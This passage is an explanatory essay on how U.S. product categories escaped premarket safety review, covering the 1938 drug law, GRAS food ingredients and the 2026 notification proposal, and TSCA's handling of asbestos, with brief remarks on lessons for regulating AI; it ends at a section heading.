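# What happens after product categories are exempted from safety review, and lessons for AI

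## What premarket review is and how a product category escapes it

Premarket review is a check that a public authority makes on a product before anyone may sell it. The product may have to pass, or the maker may only have to submit it and wait. Governments use premarket review for medicines, many medical devices and some food ingredients. Legislators and agencies have also exempted whole categories of product, such as drugs that were already on sale when the law took effect, and these exemptions can last for decades. The subject is relevant again because governments are now deciding which AI systems to check before release.

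In the United States, much of this work falls to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency responsible for drugs, medical devices, cosmetics and much of the food supply.

### The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths

Until 1938 the FDA mainly looked for violations after they had happened. The law professor David Cavers, who had advised on the first draft of a new statute, wrote in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that under the old law the FDA could not stop the sale of a drug, however lethal, if the drug met its own standard of strength and carried no false label.

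In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors had used safely as a tablet and powder to treat streptococcal infections. The firm's chief chemist found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then the company sent out 633 shipments. Nobody tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required them to. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that it killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats.

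Physicians in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association on 11 October, the association's laboratory isolated the poison, and a New York physician alerted the FDA three days later. The agency then put nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists on the search. They worked through order slips and prescriptions that identified patients only by descriptions such as "Betty Jane, 9 months old". With state and local officials, they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA's legal ground was a technicality, that "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and this one contained no alcohol. Ballentine noted that if the firm had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no charge to bring.

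A bill to replace the old law had been before Congress since 1933. Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had passed any of the earlier versions, since they would have given the FDA a better reason to seize the drug but no chance to review it before it was sold. In response to the deaths, the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) forbade anyone to ship a "new drug" between states without an effective application. The maker had to file full reports of its safety investigations, the drug's composition, how it was made, and the proposed label. The application took effect on the sixtieth day unless the Secretary of Agriculture, who then oversaw the FDA, postponed or refused it. The Secretary had to refuse it if the tests were inadequate, if they did not show the drug to be safe, or if there was too little information to tell.

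Ballentine, who worked in the FDA's public affairs office, credits the new-drug clause with sparing the country a thalidomide disaster 25 years later. Other countries had approved thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, but the FDA had refused to. This is the agency's own account, but the contrast with 1937 is hard to dismiss, because the FDA made its decision before the drug was in general sale and inspectors did not have to track down bottles. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring proof of effectiveness as well as safety.

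### Approval, clearance and notification

Advertisers like to call products "FDA approved", often incorrectly. In *Is It Really 'FDA Approved'?*, the FDA distinguishes several kinds of permission that people often confuse.

Approval means that the authority examines evidence about the product itself and must say yes. A company must show that a new drug is safe and effective for its intended use and that the company can make it to federal quality standards. The strictest route for medical devices, called premarket approval, generally requires clinical evidence and applies to the highest-risk devices, such as mechanical heart valves.

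To get clearance, a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. This route is called 510(k), after a section number in the statute. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court cited figures from a 1987 hearing showing that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) submission and 1,200 on a premarket approval. According to Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, about 98% of the devices that need any review go through 510(k).

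Sources disagree about how much a patient can infer from clearance. The Court in *Lohr* described 510(k) as "focused on equivalence, not safety". The FDA says in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* that safety and effectiveness underlie every finding of equivalence and that its staff review safety and performance data. Shapiro likewise defends the method as a test of whether the new device is at least as safe and effective as the old one. Both descriptions can be right, because 510(k) compares a device with its predicate, and if nobody ever tested the predicate properly, the comparison cannot supply the missing evidence.

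Notification requires the least work from the authority. The maker files information, waits a fixed time, and may then sell unless officials object. A company must notify the FDA at least 75 days before selling a dietary supplement with certain new ingredients, and at least 90 days before selling a new infant formula. Infant formula is also heavily regulated in other ways, with federal nutrient requirements and inspection of every factory at least once a year. Although a 510(k) submission is formally a "premarket notification", the device may not go on sale until the FDA has found it equivalent to a legally marketed device, which is why people in the field say "cleared".

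### Checks that come after sale

Two other checks, postmarket surveillance and withdrawal of approval, work only once people are using a product. Postmarket surveillance means collecting evidence of harm. For drugs, this includes voluntary reports from doctors, insurers and companies, and searches of electronic health records. Makers of devices with premarket approval must report incidents in which the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The FDA can withdraw a device's approval, and must do so if it finds the device unsafe as labelled.

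The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that the agency's power falls sharply once a product goes on sale. Until then, a company cannot earn anything without the regulator's consent, so it has a strong reason to produce evidence. Afterwards, the regulator has to find the problem and then force a response. The 1937 search fits this account, though the harm was easy to detect because the victims fell ill within weeks with the same distinctive signs of kidney failure. Surveillance is much less likely to catch a harm that takes years to appear or resembles a common disease.

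Liability, the other check after a product reaches the market, also has limits. Injured people can sue, and the prospect of paying them may make a firm careful. But the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device introduced in 1970, caused serious infections and several deaths and led to thousands of claims. Many observers concluded that lawsuits alone could not control the risks of dangerous devices. Congress brought devices under federal review in 1976.

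Device makers that get lighter review are also more exposed to lawsuits. Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed because of what her doctor thought was a defective lead, a part the FDA had cleared through 510(k). In 1996, the Supreme Court held that federal law did not bar her negligence and strict-liability claims against the maker. By contrast, in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Court held that federal law did bar state claims challenging the safety or effectiveness of a heart catheter that had gone through premarket approval. Lawsuits therefore still put some pressure on makers of devices exempted from full review, but only after someone is injured and sues.

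### Five ways out of review

A category can escape in any of these ways:

- Grandfathering exempts products because they were already on the market when review began. In 1976 Congress let existing high-risk devices stay on sale until the FDA issued a regulation demanding premarket approval.
- Exclusion by legal definition writes a category out of the terms of the law. In 1938 Congress defined "cosmetic" so that it did not include soap.
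- Self-determination lets the maker decide for itself that its product meets the conditions of an exemption. A food company may conclude that its own ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" and sell it without telling the FDA.
- Enforcement discretion is an agency's stated choice not to apply a rule that legally covers a product. The FDA has for years tolerated many prescription drugs that lack the approval they need.
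- A size or capability threshold excuses whatever falls below a set line. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee in 2023 an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", which would leave smaller AI efforts alone.

Exclusions can be made for reasons that have little to do with safety. Soap makers told the Senate that states would copy the federal definition of cosmetics into their cosmetic taxes, and that "a tax on cleanliness is a tax on health". An exclusion also doesn't always cover every use of a product. For example, soap sold with a claim to treat disease is legally a drug.

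Real categories tend to combine several of the five routes, as unapproved prescription drugs did. The 1938 definition of "new drug" excluded medicines already on sale, if their labels kept the same claims about use, and drugs that qualified experts generally recognized as safe. Between 1938 and 1962, many manufacturers decided for themselves that their products were generally recognized as safe and launched them. Others copied drugs that the FDA had approved, and the agency treated the original approval as covering the copies. In its guidance document *Marketed Unapproved Drugs* (2011), the FDA estimated that perhaps several thousand drug products were on sale illegally without approval.

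For a time the FDA also took no action against new products that resembled unapproved medicines sold since before 1962. One was E-Ferol, a high-strength vitamin E injection for intravenous use, which investigators in 1983 linked to adverse reactions in about 100 premature infants, 40 of whom died. The next year a congressional committee complained about the thousands of other unapproved drugs, and the FDA widened its enforcement policy to cover all unapproved prescription drugs, but it did not remove them all. In 2011 the agency announced that it would act immediately against any unapproved drug launched from then on, while those already on sale would remain subject to its list of priorities. This policy in effect grandfathered the products already on sale a second time, though it gave them no legal right to stay on the market.

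### Who has to prove what

Who bears the burden of proof determines whether a product can be sold when nobody knows if it is safe. Premarket review keeps such a product off the market until the maker shows that it is safe, while an exemption lets it stay on the market until the authority shows that it is dangerous.

Having to prove that a product is dangerous is expensive for a government. Under the 1938 Act, officials could seize a harmful drug even if it was not "new", but they had to prove the danger in court, before a jury if the owner asked for one. Cavers reported that under the earlier law, the government took ten years and spent $75,000 to get fraudulent tuberculosis claims removed from the label of a remedy that was originally a horse liniment.

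Approval also shifts the burden to the government, though less than exemption does. Once an application had taken effect, the Secretary could suspend it only after giving notice, holding a hearing and finding either that new evidence showed the drug to be unsafe or that the maker had filed untrue statements. But the government already had the maker's test reports, formula and manufacturing methods. It may have no such information about an exempt product, and may not know that the product exists. The FDA admitted in 2011 that it lacked complete data on unapproved drugs and had to identify them before it could act.

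Exemptions also differ a good deal in who bears a second burden, that of showing that a product belongs in the exempt category. A firm that claims grandfather status for a drug has to prove it, and the courts have read the two drug grandfather clauses, of 1938 and 1962, very narrowly. The FDA believes that hardly any drug now on sale qualifies, because nearly all have changed in formulation, dosage, intended patients or some other respect. Under self-determination, the maker judges its own eligibility, and the authority must discover that judgment before it can contest it. Under a threshold, the burden depends on who does the measuring. An exemption that requires the maker to prove eligibility leaves a much smaller gap than its wording suggests, provided that someone enforces it.

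### Who can end an exemption

A reversal is a binding act that ends or narrows an exemption. It can come from a legislature, an agency or a court.

A legislature can rewrite the whole scheme, but it needs a majority and some public attention. The 1938 Act took five years and one day from the first bill. Cavers blamed the delay partly on how widely the opposition was spread, since the food, drug and cosmetic industries had small firms in every Representative's district. He also blamed the newspapers, which feared losing advertising revenue. By his count, the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. The FDA had toured an exhibit of harmful products that the old law allowed, including a radium tonic that killed its users and an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. After the elixir deaths, by contrast, a separate bill to control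 new drugs passed the Senate without debate, and the clause became law about eight months after the poisonings. According to an older FDA history, this was neither the first nor the last time that Congress passed a public health bill only after a therapeutic disaster.

An agency can often act without a new statute, but it is held back by limited staff, slow procedure and the needs of people who rely on the product. When the FDA decided in 1997 that all oral levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine, needed approval, it gave manufacturers three years to comply and later extended that to four, because patients had no adequate substitute. Procedure can cause much longer delays. After 1962 the FDA had to re-examine more than 3,400 drugs that it had approved for safety alone, and it let products stay on sale while their makers sought hearings. Some of those proceedings were still open in 2011. Opponents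 can also go to court. In 1938 apple growers, who disliked federal limits on pesticide residues, nearly won a clause that would have let any one of more than 80 district courts halt a regulation nationwide. Congress weakened the clause before passage, after the Secretary of Agriculture said that keeping the old law would be better than accepting the clause.

Courts are less exposed to lobbying than legislatures, and they have narrowed exemptions by interpretation, as with the drug grandfather clauses. But they must wait for someone to bring a case, and they are bound by the text Congress wrote. They are also slow. Lohr's pacemaker failed in December 1990, she sued in 1993, and the Supreme Court ruled in June 1996 only that her claims could go forward.

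Three questions therefore apply to any exempted category. The first is how people discovered the harm, whether through a doctor's report, a lawsuit or a planned study, or by accident. The second is whether a legislature, an agency or a court reversed the exemption and, if so, how long the reversal lag was, meaning the years between the first strong evidence of harm and a reversal that lasted. The third is what prevented or delayed reversal, especially where the exemption was sticky, meaning that it survived even though the evidence or the responsible officials favoured ending it.

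## Food ingredients that companies may declare safe themselves, 1958 to 2026

In 1958, twenty years after Congress required companies to submit new drugs for review, the Food Additives Amendment required companies to get the FDA's approval before using a food additive. But the law's definition of "food additive" excludes any substance that qualified experts generally recognize as safe for its intended use, a status known as GRAS. Pew Charitable Trusts (2013), a non-profit research organisation, concluded that Congress had intended the exemption for common food ingredients. Companies have used the exemption to sell an estimated 1,000 chemicals without telling the FDA. In August 2026, the agency proposed requiring companies to tell it about such chemicals.

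### What the 1958 law exempts

Food that contains an unsafe additive is "adulterated" and therefore illegal to sell. An additive counts as unsafe until the FDA issues a regulation setting out how companies may use it. A company requests that regulation by filing a petition with its safety data. The public may comment, and the FDA decides whether there is a reasonable certainty of no harm. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described this process in *Food Safety* (2010).

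A GRAS substance is exempt from this entire review. A company can support GRAS status with scientific evidence or with a history of common use in food before 1958, as with spices. The scientific route has no cut-off date, so a company can use it for a chemical that nobody has eaten before.

The exemption covers a particular use of a substance, so an ingredient that is GRAS in one food may not be in another. Caffeine is GRAS in some products, for example, but in 2010 the FDA was looking into companies that had added it to alcoholic drinks, a practice the agency had learned of partly from media reports.

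The legal test for GRAS is no easier than the test for additives. *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, the economic analysis that the FDA issued with its 2026 proposal, explains that a GRAS use needs the same quantity and quality of evidence as an approved additive. All the data needed to establish safety must also be public, and qualified experts must generally agree on what they show. A safety finding that a company keeps in its own files fits this test badly. But the company applies the test itself, and if it doesn't disclose its finding, outsiders can't point out a mistake.

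### How notice became voluntary

The FDA at first tried to say which substances were GRAS. It published a list in 1959, while acknowledging that a complete one would be "impracticable". In 1969 new evidence raised doubts about cyclamate salts, a class of sweeteners that the FDA had considered GRAS. The agency banned them, and the President ordered a review of the other GRAS substances.

An independent scientific committee then examined 422 ingredients between 1972 and 1982 and questioned the safety of 35. For 30 of those, it expected the FDA to revoke GRAS status unless someone produced evidence of safety. By December 2009 the FDA had affirmed 17 of the 35 as GRAS. It had issued no regulation on the other 18, and officials could not readily tell GAO why. It had not revoked the GRAS status of any of the 18 or carried out another systematic review.

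From 1972 companies could also voluntarily ask the FDA to affirm that a new ingredient was generally recognized as safe (GRAS). The FDA then reviewed the ingredient's safety, took public comments and published its reasons. In 1997 the agency decided that this took too many resources and proposed a simpler system, in which a company sends a notice explaining why it considers the ingredient's intended use GRAS, and the FDA replies with a letter. The FDA no longer affirms that ingredients are GRAS. Its letter may say that it has no questions, that the notice does not give a sufficient basis for GRAS status, or that it has stopped its evaluation at the company's request.

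In its proposal, the FDA (1997) weighed four options, from doing nothing to withdrawing from companies' GRAS decisions. None would have required companies to notify the agency of those decisions, but it hoped that an easier procedure would persuade more of them to do so voluntarily. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, urged the FDA to ask Congress for the power to require notice.

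The FDA ran the programme under the unfinished proposal for 19 years. It confirmed the voluntary system in *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2016), a final rule that took effect on 17 October 2016. In 1997 it had said it would randomly audit companies' safety files, but by 2010 it had not audited any. FDA officials told GAO that they were not concerned about companies making GRAS decisions without notifying the agency, because the law makes companies responsible for those decisions. GAO disagreed and recommended that the FDA develop a strategy for requiring basic information about every GRAS decision, a recommendation it still lists as open.

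### How many ingredients, and who judged them

The FDA once kept a database called Everything Added to Food in the United States, which it acknowledged was incomplete. The agency cannot count ingredients that companies do not report, so every figure for these ingredients is an estimate.

In 2011 Thomas Neltner and colleagues, working for Pew, estimated that US law allowed more than 10,000 chemicals in human food. Pew Charitable Trusts' *What Did Pew Health Group Find in its Review* (2012) attributes about two-thirds of the clearances to federal agencies and the rest, more than 3,000, to manufacturers or a trade association's expert panel. The team used published notices and reports, and interviews with people in the food industry, to estimate that companies had cleared about 1,000 chemicals without notice. This figure excludes flavourings and ingredients in common use before 1958.

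The FDA still relies on this estimate. In 2026 it took 1,000 as the lower bound, assumed an upper bound of 3,000, and used the midpoint, 2,000, for its calculations. It presented no new data to support the upper bound.

NRDC, an environmental group, searched company websites, trade journals and public records and identified 275 chemicals from 56 companies that appeared to be on sale under undisclosed GRAS decisions. This is weaker evidence than a company's own admission, since NRDC inferred the status from marketing and the lack of any FDA clearance, but it does show that companies sell chemicals this way.

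Estimates of how many new ingredients escape review each year vary more widely. According to the Environmental Defense Fund (2023), the FDA had estimated that companies declared 82 new chemicals GRAS each year and notified it of 64, leaving 18 unreviewed. The group thought the unreviewed number could be as high as 130, citing an eight-week search in which it found 10 such chemicals. That pace comes to about 65 a year, so 130 would be right only if the search missed half of them. In 2026 the FDA estimated that requiring notice would bring in about 99 more notices a year, including 22 for flavourings, which is much closer to the group's range than to the agency's earlier figure of 18.

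The people who make these safety findings generally work for the company or are chosen by someone it pays. *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) examined 451 GRAS decisions that companies had notified to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made the safety finding in 22% of them, an employee of a consulting firm in 13%, and a panel picked by the manufacturer or its consultant in the other 64%. The study found no decisions made by a standing panel that a third party had selected. It covered only decisions that companies were willing to show the FDA, and nobody has been able to do the same count for the undisclosed ones.

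A conflict of interest does not prove that a finding is wrong. Two food scientists told GAO that there are few qualified experts, and many will have some tie to the industry. But the flavouring industry had already found a way to reduce the problem. Its trade association uses a standing panel of eight academics, who must disclose their financial interests and do not know which company submitted the substance. The association also sends the panel's findings to the FDA.

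In 2022 the FDA issued guidance on how companies should choose panels, but decided not to require notices to include information about panellists' independence. *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) found that conflicts of interest persisted.

Of the 1,215 notices that the FDA had finished with by March 2025, only 23 ended in an objection. Another 961 received a no-questions letter, and 231 ended because the company asked the agency to stop. Companies may be sending in only their stronger cases, and they can withdraw before a refusal. The FDA has offered meetings before submission, and GAO noted that a company may decide not to file if officials expect the evidence to fall short. A company that withdrew or decided not to file could still sell the ingredient.

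### Trans fat and tara flour

Food makers had used partially hydrogenated vegetable oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, since long before 1958. Over decades, epidemiologists linked trans fat to coronary heart disease by comparing the diets and health of large groups of people. In May 2004 a citizen petition asked the FDA to act on that evidence. The agency set up a review team the same year, and from January 2006 it required food labels to state trans fat content. In 2010 it told GAO that it would issue its findings that year.

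In 2015 the FDA ruled that the oils were not GRAS. The reversal came 11 years after the petition and more than 20 years after the large studies of the early 1990s. The delay was not unusual for the agency. GAO looked at 11 petitions about GRAS substances filed between 2004 and 2008 and found that the FDA had decided only one. In most of the other cases the agency blamed limited resources and other priorities.

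Researchers could at least study trans fat, because they knew it was in margarine and baked food. GAO pointed out that outside scientists cannot study an ingredient that a company has told nobody about.

In 2022 people in the United States fell ill, some with liver injury, after eating a frozen lentil dish. Investigators worked back from the dish to one of its ingredients, tara flour, a protein-rich powder made from the seeds of a South American tree. In 2024 the FDA concluded that tara flour in food was not GRAS. That was much faster than for trans fat, but it happened only after people got sick. As with the 1937 elixir, the victims became ill soon after consuming the same product.

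Harm from many other ingredients would be harder to trace. GAO warned in 2010 that a food may contain so many ingredients that health authorities would find it difficult, perhaps impossible, to trace a problem to one GRAS substance, especially if the FDA did not know that anyone was using it. The FDA now accepts much of this argument. It wrote in its 2026 analysis that it may learn that it needs to act on an unsafe additive "only after a public health concern emerges".

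### The proposed rule of August 2026

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of Health and Human Services, directed the FDA in March 2025 to explore ending the practice of selling GRAS ingredients without notifying the agency. The FDA published its proposal, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), on 11 August 2026. Anyone who sells a substance as GRAS in human or animal food would have to send the FDA a notice explaining why it qualifies, unless an exception applied. The comment period closes on 9 December 2026.

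*FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (Gibson Dunn, 2026) lists seven exceptions to the proposed notification requirement for human food. Most cover uses that the FDA has already considered, such as those with a no-questions letter or a listing in its regulations. Another covers natural ingredients that people widely ate for their nutrients before 1958 and that have no known harmful effects, which is close to the familiar food that the original exception was meant for. Substances that people consume in only tiny amounts are also exempt.

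The widest exception is for ingredients already on sale. For one year after the rule takes effect, a company could file a "streamlined submission" for such an ingredient without including the safety data. The company would have to disclose any earlier notice whose evaluation the FDA had stopped. It could not use this option if the FDA had already found the basis for the ingredient's GRAS status insufficient. The FDA would list the submissions publicly and use them to decide which ingredients to look at again.

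The FDA expects about 6,740 streamlined submissions, including flavourings and repeat filings for the same substance. It states that posting a submission does not mean the agency has reviewed the ingredient's GRAS status. The FDA estimated that requiring full notices for all these older ingredients would raise the annual cost from about $10.5 million to $31.1 million. It thought the benefits could also be larger, because a full notice contains much more information. But it could not put a monetary value on the benefits of either version, so its analysis does not show which has the greater net benefit.

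Consumer Reports, in *A Regulatory Mirage* (2026), criticised the proposal for not requiring safety evaluations before sale and for neglecting evidence on existing ingredients. CSPI (2026) called it an important step forward but made a similar complaint about chemicals already in use. The proposal would, in effect, add a second grandfather clause. The first covered ingredients people had eaten for generations, while this one would cover any chemical a company had put on the market before the rule took effect, however recently.

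The rule would take effect 60 days after final publication, and companies would then have 18 months to comply. If the FDA published a final rule in the middle of 2027, companies would not have to comply until early 2029.

### Why notice is not approval

Under the proposal, a company could begin selling an ingredient before sending the notice and continue selling it during the FDA's evaluation, which could take 180 days from filing, plus two extensions of 90 days each. Sherman (2026), in *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*, reports that FDA officials repeated at an October webinar that the exemption from premarket approval would remain.

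| Route | Must the company tell the FDA? | Must it send safety evidence? | Can it sell before the FDA answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food additive petition | Yes | Yes | No |
| GRAS notice today | No | Only if it files | Yes |
| GRAS notice under the proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Streamlined submission under the proposal | Yes, or it must file a full notice | No | Yes |

The proposal would therefore do some good by ending the secrecy. The FDA would know which companies sell which ingredients and could check outbreaks of illness against a list of them. Researchers and consumer groups could read the notices and find weak evidence. The EU also seeks publicity by requiring makers to register AI systems that they have assessed as not high-risk.

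But the burden would stay with the government in the cases that matter most. An ingredient supported by poor evidence would remain on sale while the FDA reviewed the notice, and an unfavourable letter would not by itself remove it from sale. The agency would still have to follow up with a warning letter, a seizure or some other action. Companies would therefore lack the strong incentive that premarket review gives them to supply good evidence.

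Enforcement also looks weak. If a company failed to notify the FDA, the agency would count that as a factor in deciding which ingredients to review after sale. This would work only if the FDA noticed the company, and the agency is least likely to notice companies that never file.

Staff shortages may weaken the rule further. The FDA answered 79% of notices within 180 days from 1998 to 2004, but only 44% from 2005 to 2008, when it was short of money and key staff. The new rule would more than double the number of notices, and Gibson Dunn points out that the FDA has not estimated the resources it would need to handle them. A backlog would lengthen the time that unreviewed ingredients spend on the market, whereas under an approval system it would delay their sale.

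### Whether the FDA has the power

In 2010 FDA officials told GAO that the agency would have to seek authority from Congress to require notice of every GRAS decision. Morrison Foerster's *Proposed Food Additive Reporting Would Upend Decades of Voluntary Disclosure* (2026) summarises an interview in which Brian Sylvester, a partner at the law firm, said that this earlier position could lead to legal challenges and predicted that parts of the proposal may not survive in their current form. In *Self-GRAS No More?*, the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory also expects a significant challenge and points to the FDA's 2016 rulemaking.

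The FDA replies that the notice is not a premarket review. It argues that the law already gives it the job of finding food substances that have escaped a safety review, and that notices would help it do this efficiently. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, described the proposal as closing an information gap while "respecting the limitation to our authority". This legal position probably explains much of the proposal's design. If the FDA stopped companies from selling until it had replied, it would be much harder to argue that it was only collecting information, and a court could more easily find that it had rewritten the exemption Congress enacted.

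Congress could remove the doubt. JD Supra's *Reforming GRAS* describes the Better Food Disclosure Act of 2025, a Senate bill that would treat a GRAS substance as adulterated unless it met new conditions such as listing. This would enforce the duty to notify much more strongly than a place in the queue for review would. The Department of Health and Human Services has urged Congress to legislate, but in August 2026 no GRAS bill before Congress had sponsors from both parties. The likely disputes were over enforcement powers, FDA funding, and whether federal law should override state law.

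New York's legislature has passed a bill that would make companies disclose the safety evidence for GRAS ingredients already in food, which the FDA's streamlined path would not require. In August the bill was waiting for the governor's signature.

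## Industrial chemicals already in use when review began, 1976 to 2026

The FDA has often failed to act on food ingredients because it did not know that companies were using them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pollution and industrial chemicals, knew that companies were using asbestos and spent ten years gathering evidence that it kills people. But in 1991 a federal court threw out most of the agency's ban. The law let existing chemicals stay in use until the EPA proved both that they were dangerous and that no milder restriction would be enough.

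### New chemicals and old ones

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 covers industrial chemicals such as solvents, flame retardants and insulating materials. A company that wants to make a new one must notify the EPA at least 90 days in advance, and the agency can then restrict the chemical or demand more information. Under the original Act, the company could go ahead if the EPA took no action within the 90 days. It did not have to run safety tests before filing.

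Chemicals already in commerce did not have to go through even that. The EPA compiled an inventory of them, and a chemical on the inventory did not count as new. Congress thereby grandfathered tens of thousands of substances at once and set no date by which anyone had to review them. (The EU has made a related choice in its grace period for AI systems already on the market.)

The EPA could restrict an existing chemical only by writing a rule. It had to show a reasonable basis for concluding that the chemical presented an unreasonable risk. The list of possible requirements ran from a total ban down to measures such as warning labels, and the agency had to choose the "least burdensome" ones that would protect people adequately. If a company sued, judges had to strike down the rule unless "substantial evidence" in the agency's record supported it. This test is stricter than the one for most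 federal rules, which courts uphold unless they are "arbitrary and capricious".

### Asbestos before the ban

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire and most solvents. Manufacturers put it in insulation, cement, pipes and brake linings. Workers who breathe the dust can develop lung cancer, asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) or mesothelioma, a cancer of the membrane around the lungs or abdomen. These diseases often appear decades after exposure.

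The dangers of asbestos were already known in 1976. Studies of insulation workers in the 1960s had found far more deaths from lung cancer and mesothelioma than in the general population. In 1973 the federal Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld a verdict for an insulation worker against makers of asbestos products. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, credits that case with opening the modern era of asbestos litigation. In the 1976 Act, Congress ordered a phase-out of PCBs, a family of chemicals already in use, but left asbestos to the EPA.

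The EPA announced in 1979 that it was looking into asbestos. A panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1986 the agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. The EPA's *Asbestos* (1989), the final rule, prohibited the manufacture, import, processing and sale of asbestos in almost all products. The ban was to take effect in three stages, the last in 1996. The EPA estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved later counted for less.

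### Why the court rejected the ban

Manufacturers challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit, the same court that had ruled for the insulation worker. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous and agreed that the EPA could use TSCA to deal with it as a single problem, instead of leaving each hazard to the agencies in charge of workplaces, mines and consumer products.

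They objected mainly to the remedy. They read the Act as ranking remedies from the mildest to a total ban, and held that the EPA had to start with the mildest and work out the costs and benefits of each in turn. It could ban a product only after showing that the milder measures would not reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The EPA had compared having no new rules with ending all manufacture of asbestos products. It had studied five versions of a ban, which differed only in their dates. The agency saw little point in estimating the cost of measures short of a ban because it believed that no level of exposure was free of risk, but the court said that Congress had not asked for zero risk.

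The judges also criticized the EPA's cost-benefit calculations. By the agency's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would cost $128 million to $227 million and save about three lives, or $43 million to $76 million per life. Banning asbestos shingles would cost $72 million to $106 million per life. For the rule as a whole, dividing the EPA's total cost by its total lives saved gives only about $2 million to $5 million per life. Nearly three-quarters of the deaths the rule would prevent came from brakes and similar products.

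The EPA had weakened its case by counting only the lives saved before 2000 and treating later ones as an unquantified extra. The court rightly complained that a 20-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than 30 years after the calculation stopped. But it also wanted the EPA to discount each saved life from the date the disease would have appeared rather than the date of exposure. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a death avoided 30 years from now counts as about four-tenths of a death avoided today, so a chemical that kills decades after exposure is harder to restrict than one that kills as many people quickly.

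The EPA's case was strongest for brakes, and the judges wrote that they would have been tempted to uphold that part if they had considered only the cost figures. They ruled against the agency because it had not adequately weighed the risks of substitutes. A study the EPA had commissioned from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers warned that good replacements might not be available soon, especially for older cars whose brakes had been designed around asbestos. Worse brakes could mean more road deaths, and the EPA had not estimated how many. It also had not assessed the cancer risk from the other fibres that manufacturers would use. For pipe, the likely substitute was PVC, whose manufacture involves vinyl chloride, a known carcinogen.

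Some of these were serious faults that the EPA could have corrected. It had also introduced a new method of estimating exposure after its hearings ended, so nobody could challenge the method in time. The demand to estimate the costs of every milder option was a bigger obstacle, and the court's handling of waivers added to it. The EPA had banned some uses that had no substitute yet, but a company could apply for more time if none appeared. The judges objected that this would make the company persuade the EPA. They said the agency had to justify the ban first, and needed a stronger case where no substitute existed.

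### The 25 years after the ruling

The court sent the rule back for the EPA to reconsider, but the agency never tried again under the old law. Rothschild (2024), a law review article, reports that after 1991 the EPA stopped trying to use TSCA to prohibit chemicals, and that people long regarded the Act as a dead letter.

The ruling probably discouraged the EPA from regulating other chemicals. Companies could challenge a rule directly in a regional appeals court, so a company based in Texas or Louisiana could bring its case to the court that had issued the ruling. Officials also had little reason to expect success against chemicals with weaker evidence of harm after ten years' work on asbestos, one of the best-documented carcinogens, had failed.

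Environmental groups said within days of the ruling that it proved TSCA inadequate, according to a trade report cited by Nakayama (1992). Congress did not change the legal test until 2016.

### What Congress changed in 2016

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act rewrote much of TSCA. It deleted the "least burdensome" requirement and ended automatic clearance for new chemicals, so a company must now wait for the EPA to make a finding about the risk.

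| Question about an old chemical | 1976 Act, as the court read it in 1991 | After the 2016 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Must the EPA review it? | No | Yes, in order of priority |
| Does cost affect whether the risk is unreasonable? | Yes | No |
| Which remedy must the EPA choose? | The least burdensome adequate one, after pricing milder options | One that removes the unreasonable risk |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | The EPA | The EPA |
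| What must support the rule in court? | Substantial evidence | Substantial evidence |

The EPA must still consider costs when it designs a restriction, but it can no longer conclude that a risk is reasonable because removing it would be expensive. The last two rows mattered a great deal in 2026.

### Could anyone have reviewed them all at once?

Defenders of the 1976 exemption can fairly say that the EPA was six years old and could not have examined tens of thousands of chemicals at once. Taking each one off the market until its maker had filed safety data would have shut down much of American industry. The FDA's re-examination of older drugs took decades, which supports their argument.

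There is a good argument for reviewing existing chemicals in a queue, because they can stay on sale in the meantime and the economy does not stop. The 1976 Act did not set up a queue, but the 2016 Act required the EPA to sort chemicals into high and low priority and to have at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way within three and a half years. Each evaluation should take about three years, and when the EPA finishes one it must start another. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must restrict the chemical.

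Twenty evaluations every three years would cover fewer than 700 chemicals in a century, so a priority system helps only if officials put the most dangerous chemicals first. The EPA has also fallen behind on the restrictions that should follow the evaluations. In mid-2026, Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* listed fourteen chemicals for which the Act required the agency to propose rules, and three more that still needed final rules.

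Asbestos would have been near the front of any queue for review, and the EPA had finished reviewing it by 1986. The agency had evidence of harm and wanted to act on it, but it lost in court because of what the Act required it to prove about the alternatives, not because it lacked staff.

### The 2024 ban

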